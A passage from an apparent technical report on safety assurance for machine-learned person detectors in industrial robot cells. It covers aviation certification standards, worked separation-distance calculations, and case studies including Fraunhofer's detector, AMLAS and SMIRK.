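Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and a separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would require as due in June 2027. An American report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concludes that aviation still needs new standards and certification processes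 for AI.

Aviation grades components by the harm their failure could cause, with A as the highest level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, and that the first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D. Level B is broadly for failures that could kill or badly injure a few people on board, which is about the worst that most industrial robots could do to people near them. A designer can sometimes lower a component's level by adding a second, independent component. Even so, aviation does not yet offer a method for assuring a learned component that is the only protection against a fatal injury.

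In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small level D neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore its recommendations. A learned system that detects other aircraft is a closer parallel to the person detector. It might be certified early in 2026, according to EASA's AI programme manager, cited in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. EASA (2026) listed no such approval in a summary of its AI work for a conference that September.

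The FAA's more basic concern is that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. A team could follow every step of the W and still produce a poor detector. The FAA wants evidence about the model itself, such as its expected error, the confidence in that estimate, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. For a person detector, testers can at least measure these properties.

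### The same requirements for an end-to-end policy

The table takes five conditions on which learning assurance relies and applies them to both kinds of model.

| Question | Person detector | End-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|
| Can engineers list the input conditions? | Partly. They can list lighting, distances and camera positions, but not everything a person might look like. | Much less. They would also need every object, layout and instruction. |
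| Is there a correct answer for each input? | Nearly always. | Seldom. Many movements are acceptable, and some are safe only if the right movement follows. |
| Can people label a test set? | Yes, image by image. | Only in part. Testers have to run the policy and judge what happens. |
| Does the output change the next input? | Slightly. | Yes, at every step. |
| Does a fixed dataset exist? | Yes. | Yes for learning from demonstrations, but usually not for reinforcement learning. |

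An end-to-end policy is hard to test partly because there is often no single correct action to compare it with. If a bin holds two identical parts, the arm may pick up either, so a policy that takes the one on the right hasn't made a mistake, even if the person in the recorded demonstration took the one on the left. Testers therefore can't measure danger by how far the policy's movements differ from the demonstrated ones. They could instead label whether the gripper will pass within 20 centimetres of somebody's head. That question has a clear answer, but it tests only one safety property, not the whole policy.

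Errors are more serious in a policy than in a detector because a policy's actions affect its later inputs. A detector that gets one image in 10,000 wrong makes 0.1 errors on average over 1,000 images. Suppose a policy also makes one error in 10,000 steps, but each error takes the arm into a situation missing from its training data, from which it never recovers. Over 1,000 steps, the policy spends an average of 48 steps in unfamiliar situations, almost 500 times the detector's number of errors. This is a worst case, since real policies often do recover. But how often they recover can't be measured from recorded images, because the recordings contain the situations that the demonstrators reached, not the ones that the policy will reach.

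The same feedback makes policies slow to test. Developers can run a new version of the detector on the old test images overnight, provided they haven't tuned it to those images. But a new version of the policy moves the arm differently, so they have to run new trials. Ten thousand one-minute trials would take one arm a week. A simulator is faster, but developers then need evidence that it is accurate enough.

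A detector's output has some effect on its later inputs. If it stops the arm, the next image shows a stationary arm, and workers who learn when the arm stops may start walking closer to it. These effects are small enough to include in the test conditions.

The fixed dataset is a less clear difference between bounded functions and end-to-end policies. A policy can also learn from recorded demonstrations, and developers can check the origin and quality of those recordings much as they would check images. In reinforcement learning, however, the model produces its own data by acting, observing the outcome and learning from a reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing assurance method to reinforcement learning and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. Such work may eventually give policies a recognised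 assurance process, but it wouldn't by itself provide a list of everything a general-purpose robot might encounter.

ACAS Xu shows that a model can be easy to check even if it acts rather than perceives. It recommends manoeuvres, and each manoeuvre changes the situation it faces next, so in that respect it is a policy. It is still easier to check than most vision systems because its inputs are a few numbers and the lookup tables supply a correct answer for each input. The person detector also has a correct answer for each input, but its inputs are more complex, and a typical end-to-end policy has neither simple inputs nor a single correct answer for each one.

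### Nobody can fully specify a person either

The comparison may seem too generous to the detector, since there is no exact specification of a person. If an incomplete specification rules out assurance for a policy, a critic can fairly ask why it doesn't rule it out for a detector too.

A bounded function is easier to assure partly because people can recognise things they can't define. Annotators shown an image of a worker under a tarpaulin will usually agree on whether somebody is there, although none of them could have written a rule in advance that covered the case. So a person detector has a correct answer for almost every input, even though nobody has a complete description of all inputs. People would not agree on one right answer for most movements of a robot arm.

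Borderline cases still need written rules, such as whether a hand at the edge of the picture or a reflection in a steel door counts. For safety, the rules can count doubtful cases as "yes", though this causes more nuisance stops. A worker the camera can't see at all is a worse problem. Annotators looking at the same image will label it "nobody there", the detector will also report nobody, and the test will count the result as a success. The label therefore has to be based on who was in the room, which may require a second camera or a record of where people were standing.

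Agreement on what each image shows lets testers count errors in the images they have collected, but it doesn't help them identify the kinds of image they have failed to collect, which are the most likely source of systematic misses. The objection therefore holds against any claim that a team has completely verified a person detector. MLEAP's difficulties with completeness support the same conclusion.

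The detector still has an advantage because its errors are easy to recognise and count. Testers can state a miss rate for crouching workers, dispute it, and measure it again on the next version. Most detectors report a person when a confidence score passes a threshold, so testers can lower the threshold to get fewer misses in exchange for more nuisance stops. They can measure both effects on the same test set. An end-to-end policy has no comparable setting that makes all its movements safer by a measurable amount.

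Unlike the policy, a narrow detector can also stay the same for years, so evidence about it has time to accumulate. But that evidence is specific to one model and the conditions it was tested in. EASA wants developers who reuse a model to assess whether the old and new ODDs match. If the factory moves a camera or installs the same detector in a cold store where workers wear thick hooded jackets, part of the evidence no longer applies, and the team has to collect new images.

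## What must a person detector deliver in speed and separation monitoring?

Learning assurance begins with requirements, and most of the requirements for a person detector follow from the protective separation distance. This is the smallest distance between person and robot at which speed and separation monitoring (SSM) can still stop the robot in time. ISO published a formula for it in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the formula is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025.

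### The protective separation distance

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula's six terms:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a worker in the sorting cell walks straight toward the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves toward the worker at 1 metre per second. The safety layer takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. We assume that the intrusion distance and the two position errors add up to 0.30 metres.

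| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's movement until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.80 m |
| Sr | The arm's movement before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| Ss | The arm's movement while braking, at half its speed on average | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C, Zd, Zr | How far a body part gets into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, plus the errors in the measured positions of person and arm | Assumed | 0.30 m |
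| Sp | Protective separation distance | | 1.45 m |

The person's own movement is more than half of the total. The earlier example of a stopping zone 0.4 metres deep left it out. Including it adds the same 0.8 metres there, so the walkway 0.7 metres beyond the arm's reach would be inside the zone even at the lower speed.

Each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the required separation, because the person walks another 0.16 metres and the arm moves another 0.10 metres at full speed. An extra 0.1 seconds of braking from the same speed adds 0.21 metres. If the policy doubles the arm's speed and the brakes stay the same, braking takes 0.6 seconds and the required separation grows to 2.58 metres. At an arm speed of 0.25 metres per second, it shrinks to 0.80 metres.

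The builder of a cell can use the formula to calculate a single worst-case distance and fix the zone around everything the arm can reach. The detector then only has to report whether anybody is in the zone. ISO/TS 15066 also allows the safety layer to recalculate the distance continuously from the actual speeds, so that the arm slows down as somebody approaches and speeds up afterwards. This saves space, but the detector must then report where the person is, and an error in position becomes as dangerous as failing to detect the person.

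The inputs also change after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works a similar example with weaker brakes and slightly larger margins and gets a required distance of 1.90 metres. It warns that heat, payload, wear and dirt on the sensors affect this distance. Under the degraded conditions in its example, the required distance rose to 2.86 metres, so a robot 2.0 metres from a person was 0.86 metres too close.

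### How fast people approach

The 1.6 metres per second is the walking speed in ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a hazard to place protective devices, which uses 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. ISO describes these speeds as proven in practice, but the 2024 edition does not cover running, jumping or falling, or people under 14. In the example, a worker running at the arm at 3 metres per second would need a separation of 2.15 metres instead of 1.45. Even a perfect detector would therefore not guarantee that the arm stops before touching someone who runs or trips toward it.

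DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) summarises a mixed-reality experiment in which DGUV's research institute checked the two speeds. Twenty people assembled parts at a real turntable beside a virtual robot surrounded by an invisible zone. Each person completed 20 cycles with a spherical zone and 20 with a box-shaped one. The measured movements supported the standard's figures for both speeds during ordinary assembly work, but the experiment doesn't show whether those figures hold for people in a hurry or a panic.

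In the experiment, the number of demands also depended on the shape of the zone. People entered the sphere much less often than the box, which was larger and had corners that stuck out into their path. Floor markings helped less than a warning area outside the zone, apparently because people could not judge from a line on the floor where the zone was at shoulder height. Individuals differed widely in how often they entered, so an estimate of demands per hour from a few careful workers could be far too low for the other workers on the shift.

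Some researchers assume that people move more slowly than the standard walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. With the paper's other figures, and if the robot brakes at a constant rate, the required separation is about 0.35 metres, compared with 0.53 metres at the standard speed. A lower speed may be justified where a person sits at a bench, but in an open cell an assessor should ask for measurements that support it.

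The new edition of ISO 13855 adds a separation distance that changes as a machine moves. Robots that walk or drive need this because their speed adds to the person's. A walking robot's stopping time is also hard to state. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that it depends on the robot's balancing policy and on where in its stride the stop begins, so engineers can only use the longest time they have measured.

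### Range, delay and position error

If the arm in the sorting cell can reach 1 metre from its base, a fixed zone has to extend 2.45 metres from the base in every direction. A camera on a 4-metre ceiling directly above the base is 4.7 metres from the edge of the zone at floor level. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) found that their depth camera located body parts reliably only up to 4 metres. At 6 metres, the depth error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. At double speed, the arm would need a zone 3.58 metres in radius, which the ceiling camera could not cover alone.

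The reaction time of 0.2 seconds has to cover everything from the camera's exposure through the network's calculation to the safety controller's command to brake. With a camera that takes ten images a second, half of that time can pass before the person appears in any image. If somebody steps in just after an exposure, the system also has to finish processing the old image before it starts on the new one. Bricher and Müller measured their longest delays in this case. The longest delay must be used in the formula, although developers often quote a network's average speed. If a method waits for several images, as the nine-frame system described earlier does, the reaction time must also include that wait.

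A system test should therefore measure the delay from outside the system. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a protocol from a European project on robot safety testing, uses a high-speed camera to check whether an arm with 3D laser sensors keeps its distance. The same approach would work for a learned detector, since an outside camera records the person and the arm regardless of how the system processes what it senses.

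Each centimetre of position error adds a centimetre to the required separation distance. If the detector places a worker 20 centimetres farther away than they are, the error is dangerous because the worker is 20 centimetres too close when the arm starts braking. Placing the worker too near only causes a nuisance stop.

Distinguishing people from carts can reduce such stops. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a shorter distance for carts than for people, because hitting a cart costs money but injures nobody. If the detector mistook a worker for a cart, the worker would get only the cart's distance, so this error counts as a miss even though the detector reported an object. Himmelsbach and colleagues also tried thermal cameras, which detected people up to 4 metres away, but clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal.

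The detector must also detect several people at once. Hartmann and colleagues note that the instruction handbook for an SSM application must now state the number of people as well as the stopping distances. Testers would need images with that many people in the zone, including some who partly hide others.

### Arms, crouching people and blind spots

The 0.30 metres in the worked example is realistic only if the detector can recognise something about as small as a hand. For a conventional sensor that reliably detects objects 30 millimetres across, ISO 13855 allows 128 millimetres for how far part of the body can get through before detection. That leaves about 170 millimetres of the 0.30 metres for the position errors.

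DGUV gives figures for coarser sensors. If the smallest object a sensor reliably detects is 55 millimetres across, it typically detects an arm from the elbow up, so a hand and forearm can get 388 millimetres into the zone before the sensor detects the person. A sensor with a 70-millimetre limit can't reliably detect an arm, so the allowance rises to 850 millimetres, the length of an outstretched arm. With DGUV's other margins, the distance in the sorting cell rises to 1.64 metres for the first sensor and 2.12 metres for the second, a difference of almost half a metre on every side.

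A learned detector does not fit this scale well. A light curtain reacts to any object above a certain size, but a network trained on whole people might detect a hand in one image and miss an entire arm in another because a pillar hides the rest of the body. Unless the developers can show that the network detects an arm when the rest of the body is hidden, it is safer to allow the full 850 millimetres.

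If the arm restarts automatically after a stop, the detector also has to keep detecting people after they enter the zone, including a worker who walks in upright and then kneels behind a fixture. This is much harder than detecting people at the zone's edge.

DGUV's research institute tested how easily people can crawl under a zone, in a field test with 43 school pupils aged 14 or over, since they are the smallest people that ISO 13855 covers. When the invisible zone began 300 millimetres above the floor, 41 of the 43 got under it. At 250 millimetres, 30 out of 41 did, and at 200 millimetres only one did. The old edition of ISO 13855 permitted a gap of 300 millimetres. The new edition sets the limit at 200 millimetres when a device has to detect a whole person entering, and allows 300 only if a risk assessment shows that this is enough.

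Camera systems that look for any object need a gap between the monitored volume and the floor, because measurement errors would otherwise make them report the floor as an obstacle. A learned detector could in principle monitor all the way down to the floor, because it distinguishes people from concrete by appearance. Its developers would then have to include crawling people in the training and test data. The pupils crawled at no more than about 0.4 metres per second, so a crawling person can spend several seconds in the zone, giving the system repeated chances to detect them.

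A large object between the camera and a worker, like the box in the earlier example, creates another blind spot. For a sensor that hangs above the robot, DGUV recommends extending the zone upward in a cone to the sensor and treating any large object in the cone as an intrusion. A learned detector that looks only for people would ignore a raised panel and report that the floor behind it was empty. It is safer to count every area the cameras can't see as occupied. In the sorting cell this would cause many nuisance stops, because the arm and the carts constantly block part of the view, so the builder needs enough cameras to see around them.

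### Setting the robot's speed by body part

Bricher and Müller examined the benefit of a detector that recognises individual body parts. ISO/TS 15066 allows contact between a robot and a person if force and pressure stay below limits that vary by body part. When somebody comes close, their system keeps the arm moving, but slowly enough that a collision with the nearest body part would stay within the limits.

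They first measured collision forces and pressures to find those speeds for their tool and task. The arm could move at 200 millimetres per second near a thigh, 50 near the head and up to 1,600 away from people. In the main test, a KUKA arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs on the same block. A colour and depth camera fed one of four networks. One drew a box around the person, one traced the person's outline, one located the joints and one traced each body part separately. They compared these with a conventional laser scanner that slowed the arm to the lowest speed whenever anybody was near, and with an arm that always moved at that speed.

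| Detection method | Longest delay | Person's movement in that time | Estimated depth error | Average cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 370 ms | 592 mm | 399 mm | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the person | 559 ms | 894 mm | 334 mm | 25.6 s |
| Joints | 305 ms | 488 mm | 206 mm | 22.8 s |
| Separate body parts | 812 ms | 1,299 mm | 151 mm | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | | | | 27.0 s |
| None, always slow | | | | 35.1 s |

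The best network, which was also the slowest, shortened the cycle by just over 15% compared with the scanner. Its depth error was 5 centimetres smaller than that of the network that located joints, but its longer delay let a person walk 81 centimetres further. The two networks gave the same cycle time, in part because the slower one lost track of partially hidden people less often.

Bricher and Müller compared the networks' estimates with those of a motion capture system that tracked 25 markers on one person. The figures in the table are general estimates based on means and standard deviations, not worst cases. When the person sat 5.5 metres away with arms stretched out, the body-part network's position for the left forearm was off by almost a metre on average along one axis, and the network found no usable position for it in 41% of measurements. The joint network failed to locate the right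 upper arm in 31% of measurements when the person stood only 2.5 metres away. The box network failed to locate the person in 7% of measurements during a box-lifting task, which was much like the task on which the Fraunhofer detector failed.

The study's separation distances are also shorter than the full formula would give. Bricher and Müller left out the stopping distance because their arm slows down instead of stopping. They set the intrusion distance to zero because one pixel covers less than a centimetre at 4 metres, but a network needs far more than one pixel to recognise a hand. They counted only about 5 millimetres of arm movement during the reaction time, which is how far the arm travels in the 3 milliseconds it takes to read the joint angles. The formula, however, applies the same reaction time to the robot as to the person. An arm moving toward the worker at full speed could cover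 up to 1.3 metres during the body-part network's longest delay, or less if it was already slowing down for part of that time.

With longer distances, the arm would have to slow down earlier, and some of the 15% would disappear. Bricher and Müller call their work a feasibility study, not a certifiable safety system. They acknowledge that it covered one person, one task and ten runs per method, with no statistical tests and a simplified comparison. They report cycle times, but not how often the arm moved too fast for the nearest body part. The study is decent evidence that recognising body parts can save time, but it says very little about how many injuries such a system would prevent.

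### Detecting its own faults

The formula holds only while the detector works as specified, so the safety layer needs to detect failures quickly. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2, has a separate clause on detecting failures and faults. For a camera-based detector, the faults include a dirty lens, a camera knocked out of position, and an overloaded processor that delivers results late.

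A frozen image of an empty aisle is especially dangerous because the network will keep correctly reporting that nobody is in the picture. Numbering and timestamping the images lets the safety controller detect the repetition. The time the controller waits for a fresh result before it stops the arm counts toward the reaction time. Checking once a second is too slow for the sorting cell, since a person can walk 1.6 metres between checks, which is more than the separation distance.

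These checks find broken equipment, but they don't reveal when a working network fails to detect someone. In Bricher and Müller's system, a safety-rated controller passed the speed limit on to the arm, but it could not check whether the network had missed a forearm. The network's output is the same when it misses a worker as when the aisle is empty. Catching that error requires a second source of information that does not depend on recognising people, such as the conventional motion detector in the Fraunhofer lab.

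## How is a learned person detector built and argued to be safe?

The Fraunhofer lab in Munich offers the fullest public example of a learned detector with such a second source. Machinery standards don't yet cover how to develop a learned safety function, so Kurzidem and colleagues borrowed a lifecycle from ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles. The developers write safety requirements, collect data, choose a model, measure its performance and look for ways to remedy its dangerous errors. They may have to return to any earlier step to apply a remedy. They repeat the loop until they have enough evidence for a safety argument. If no remedy works, they have to renegotiate the requirement with the people who set it.

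The developers' specification of a person is incomplete at first, so they work in a loop, adding to it whenever the detector fails a test. This is a sensible way to start, but it gives them no clear point to stop. A round of tests that reveals no new weakness may simply have missed the conditions in which the detector fails.

### From a requirement to a dataset

The project's top-level requirement is "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel", which engineers have to divide among the parts of the system. Physical safeguards cover some of it. The learned model must have a sufficiently low miss rate within the ODD, and the team defined this requirement through PL b. Kurzidem and colleagues admit that the division is difficult and that they could not derive a definite performance requirement for the model at the start.

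The division also relies on the driverless carts in the hall being safe around people. The arm can keep working when a cart passes because a collision between the two would not be a safety hazard, but the cart could still run somebody over. Kurzidem and colleagues assume that each cart has its own conventional safety function to prevent this, so their detector protects people only from the arm.

The team's ODD covers the environment (such as dust, light and temperature), the scenery (such as backgrounds, shadows and places where people may be out of view) and everything that moves, including objects that people carry. One entry limits how people move. It uses the standard speeds of 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for arms and legs, and adds an acceleration limit of 2,000 millimetres per second squared. At that acceleration, a person standing still reaches walking speed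 in 0.8 seconds, after moving 64 centimetres.

Developers can use such an entry to check that their data includes people moving at up to these speeds, since fast movement blurs an image. The entry also limits the safety claim, because a worker who runs is outside the ODD. Another part of the ODD assumes that separate measures deal with vibration and electromagnetic interference. Before using the detector in a real factory, somebody would have to check that, for instance, an overhead crane doesn't shake the cameras.

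The functional specification requires the system only to detect whether a person is in the monitored area, which is enough only for a fixed stopping zone. The team plans to use the cameras' depth images later to locate people and calculate their distance from the arm. For now, the depth images mainly make the motion detector more stable.

The team labelled its own images by drawing boxes around people and carts. It looked for situations where typical detectors struggle and recorded more of them when the dataset had too few. Kurzidem and colleagues also warn that accidental patterns in the data can distort what the model learns, for example if all the good examples come from bright days and all the bad ones from nights.

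### Three weaknesses and their remedies

The network can be a publicly available object detector, since finding people in images is a common task. This saves work, but the detector inherits the gaps in its original training data. Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the dangerous situations they found into three groups.

In the first group, something hides part or all of the person, such as the box the worker was carrying in the earlier example. The team addresses this with the three cameras, which view the scene from different angles. Adding cameras helps less if the worker has crawled into a machine and is hidden from every side. Networks that detect individual body parts or joints are another possible remedy.

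The second group consists of unusual poses. Most public datasets show people standing or walking, so a detector may miss someone who is crouching, lying on the floor or tying a shoe. Developers can add such poses to the training data, but the team chose to address the problem with the conventional motion detector.

The third weakness is unexpected appearance. A fire-protection suit or an unfamiliar uniform may change a person's outline and colours so much that the network no longer recognises a human. Extra cameras help little, because the suit looks just as unfamiliar from other angles. Kurzidem and colleagues suggest training on images with a wider range of clothing and using techniques that adapt a model to a new setting. The motion detector can also help, as long as the person moves.

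Average scores can hide all three problems, so the team inspected the failures by eye, which is slow. It also recommends keeping a library of difficult conditions for later projects to reuse. The team left evaluating its remedies to the next round of the lifecycle. No one has published a miss rate for the learned detector and the motion detector working together.

The motion detector can't detect a worker who stands still. The worker tying a shoe must have walked in first, so the motion detector should have stopped the arm then. But it can't keep the arm stopped while the worker is bent over and still, which is another reason to require a manual reset. The motion detector also has to ignore the arm's own movement, or the arm would keep stopping itself. If it does so by ignoring the image area around the arm, it will miss a hand close to the arm, where the danger is greatest.

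### What happens when a cart moves?

Fraunhofer IKS's white paper *PROTECT* describes a prototype robot arm with three zones around it. The arm runs at full speed when people are only in the outermost zone, slows down when somebody enters the middle one and stops when somebody enters the innermost. Carts don't change its speed in any zone, and telling them apart from people is a large part of what the learned detector is supposed to add.

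But a motion detector reacts to a cart as readily as to a worker. Neither the white paper nor the project description explains how the system combines its two detectors when a cart drives past. The table compares three possible rules.

| Rule | A cart passes | The network misses a walking worker | The network mistakes a worker for a cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for any person or any movement | Arm stops | Arm stops | Arm stops |
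| Ignore movement where the network reports a cart | Arm keeps working | Arm stops, unless the worker is right beside a cart | Arm keeps working |
| Ignore movement where a radio tag reports a cart | Arm keeps working | Arm stops, unless the worker is right beside a cart | Arm stops |

Stopping for any movement is the safest rule, but it brings back the nuisance stops. If 30 carts and 10 people enter the zone every hour, the arm stops 40 times, about as often as with a conventional sensor that reacts to any object. The learned detector would then matter only for people who stand still. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, reject a similar rule for emergency braking in cars. They argue that stopping for every object is too conservative, because a car has to stop for a pedestrian but may only have to slow slightly for another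 vehicle.

Ignoring movement wherever the network reports a cart removes most of those stops, but it also lets the network disable its own backup. If the network mistakes a worker in a bulky suit for a cart, the system ignores the worker's movement too, so one error defeats both detectors. The safety argument would then need a limit on how often the network mistakes a person for a cart. The white paper's requirement for the model covers missed people in general but sets no separate limit for this error.

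A more independent solution is to put radio tags on the carts. Fraunhofer IOSB's demonstrator *SafeInLoc* combines cameras with radio tags that report where things are. It is meant to let factories move safety zones by software, but the safety layer could also use the tags to identify which movements belong to carts. If a tag stopped working, the arm would stop for that cart, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous. A worker walking right beside a cart would remain a problem, because the system might attribute the worker's movement to the cart.

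The builder can also route the carts around the innermost zone. Any movement there could then stop the arm, and the system would have to tell people from carts only in the middle zone, where it slows the arm. This takes more floor space, but the network has less to get right.

So the fallback brings back the nuisance stops unless something other than the network identifies the carts or the carts stay out of the way. This effect would be worth measuring before anyone claims a productivity gain. Fraunhofer IKS discussed the project with machine builders, sensor makers and the inspection body TÜV at a workshop in late 2025 and is still asking industry and certifiers for their views.

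### Turning the evidence into an argument

By this point, the developers have an ODD, a dataset, test results, a list of weaknesses and a set of remedies. An assurance case (or safety case) is an argument, based on these, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each of these with evidence.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for arguing that a learned component is safe. Its six stages are defining the component's safety role, writing its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and putting it into the system. Each stage produces part of the argument, which developers complete with their own evidence.

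The top claim for the sorting cell's detector would be that it meets the safety requirements the system's engineers gave it. One branch of the argument would cover how the team developed the model, and another how the model behaves when running in the cell. The first branch needs evidence that the team correctly translated the safety requirements into requirements for the model. For example, "Identify pedestrians in their correct position" is too vague to test. Hawkins and colleagues turn it into a rule that the box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

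The argument also needs evidence about the data, the training and the tests. Like EASA, AMLAS requires developers to keep the data for the final check separate from the training data. Test results must support claims about robustness as well as average performance. One example requirement is that the model should identify a person whatever their pose.

The worker tying a shoe is direct evidence against that claim. The developers could collect more images of people bending down and retrain the model, or they could give part of the job to another component. Hawkins and colleagues allow that a learned component may need less assurance if a component without learning provides redundancy. The motion detector could provide that redundancy, but it would then need its own evidence, including evidence about people who stand still. If the system ignores movement near carts, the developers can't rely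 on the motion detector there in their safety argument.

Writing the case out this way makes such gaps easier to find, but it doesn't establish that the top-level requirement was right. In AMLAS, that is an explicit assumption, which the safety case for the whole system has to justify. For the sorting cell, that case would have to show that PL b is enough and that stopping the arm removes the danger.

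### SMIRK, a complete example in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case built with AMLAS. SMIRK is an emergency system that brakes a car to avoid hitting pedestrians, and it runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if it finds one.

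The team kept the ODD as small as it could. The car drives on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight at no more than 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian must be upright, so someone sitting or lying on the road is outside the ODD. Even so, the safety case needed all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

The simulator had eight human figures. The developers trained the network on three and used two others for their own tests. A separate team verified the network on the remaining three, which were new to the network.

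The network missed very few pedestrians but too often reported one where there was none, so the team added an anomaly detector. This is a second network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images. It rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and if the error is large enough, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake. The table shows the results on the verification images.

| Error | Permitted | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
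|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) |

The anomaly detector removed most of the false detections but increased the misses almost eighteenfold. SMIRK still met every requirement, because the limit for misses was a generous 7%. Borg and colleagues accepted this trade because a driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do nothing about a needless emergency stop, which may cause a fatal crash.

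Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved the male figure in the verification set, a construction worker. Misses of this figure rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the woman in business clothes rose from 74 to 87. The three training figures all wore casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected the worker because of his clothing. This is the study's most worrying result for a factory, where nearly everybody wears work clothes.

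The complete system braked in all 25 test scenarios with a pedestrian, but it hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the person started 20 metres away and ran toward a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The network detected the person at the first opportunity, but the car did not have enough distance to stop.

Borg and colleagues also found that people misunderstood the error counts. The researchers counted a miss only when the network drew no box at all. A box that overlapped too little with the pedestrian counted as a false detection, although braking would have been correct. About half of the network's 330 false detections were of this kind and involved children. Two teams with different counting rules could report very different miss rates for the same detector, so the safety case should state the counting rule alongside the miss rate.

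SMIRK shows that a team outside York can follow the method from start to finish. It is much weaker evidence that the resulting system would be safe on a real road, and the developers state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their industrial partners were highly reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for a simulation.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

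An anomaly detector like SMIRK's is one kind of run-time monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the system should rely on the network. In a factory, its output would need to have the opposite effect from SMIRK's, because stopping is normally the safe reaction. An unfamiliar input should stop the arm, and a false alarm would cause an unnecessary stop.

Reversing the reaction is not enough, though, because SMIRK runs its anomaly detector only after the network has detected a pedestrian, and only on the image area around that detection. In the sorting cell, detecting a person would already have stopped the arm, so checking the detection would add no protection. The danger is a person the network misses, and SMIRK's monitor would not run on the part of the image showing that person.

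A factory monitor would therefore have to examine the whole image, or areas picked out by another method such as depth or motion. Borg and colleagues first tried the whole image. Their anomaly detector could recognise large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a single strange object had too little effect on the result. In a factory, such a monitor could detect a failed lamp or a dirty lens, but it might not react to one worker in an unusual suit. The later version of SMIRK's monitor was also unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres, which would include almost everything in a robot cell.

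Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several kinds of difficult input that each call for a different response. A dirty lens or poor light changes the image but not what it shows, so cleaning up the image or switching to a backup sensor may help. Neither helps with a familiar object that looks different, such as a person in winter clothes in front of a detector trained in summer. The network has no correct output for an object from a category missing in training, so the system needs a reaction that doesn't depend on guessing what the object is, which in a robot cell could be a stop.

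Ferreira and colleagues also point out that unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and familiar ones dangerous. The monitor may flag a new poster on the wall as unfamiliar even though it doesn't affect the detector. It may also treat a worker bending down in ordinary clothes as familiar when the detector misses them. The network's own confidence score doesn't solve this problem, because networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

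They recommend judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch. For the sorting cell, testers could take the images in which the detector missed somebody and count how often the monitor would have stopped the arm. The testers would also need its false alarm rate. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one image in 10,000 stops the arm 3.6 times an hour. That rate may be acceptable if the monitor catches most of the misses, but not if it mainly reacts to posters.

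### A thesis with 97% accuracy

A smaller project shows that a good test score can fall far short of supporting a safety claim. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with the research institute RISE, describes a camera system built for a gate in front of a dangerous machine. The system recognises authorised people, unlocks the gate for them and switches the machine to a low-energy mode. It is unsuitable for speed and separation monitoring because it does not measure how far away people are and may take up to 15 seconds to identify them.

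Its best versions averaged about 97% accuracy on test images drawn from the study's own dataset. This dataset contained 1,800 images of three people and of backgrounds and objects, all from one controlled indoor setting. The dangerous error is to let in a stranger, but the dataset's "unknown" category consisted of backgrounds, objects and noise. The network also has to place every face in one of its known categories, so it could confidently mistake a stranger for an authorised person. The 97% accuracy provides almost no evidence of how often that would happen.

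Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson acknowledge most of this. They note that the system has no redundancy, fault diagnostics or independent monitoring, and call it a conceptual demonstration rather than a certifiable product. They kept careful records, with a source, date and checksum for each image. An assessor would want the same records for a real detector, along with test images of many people the network had never seen.

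## What failure rate can testing show?

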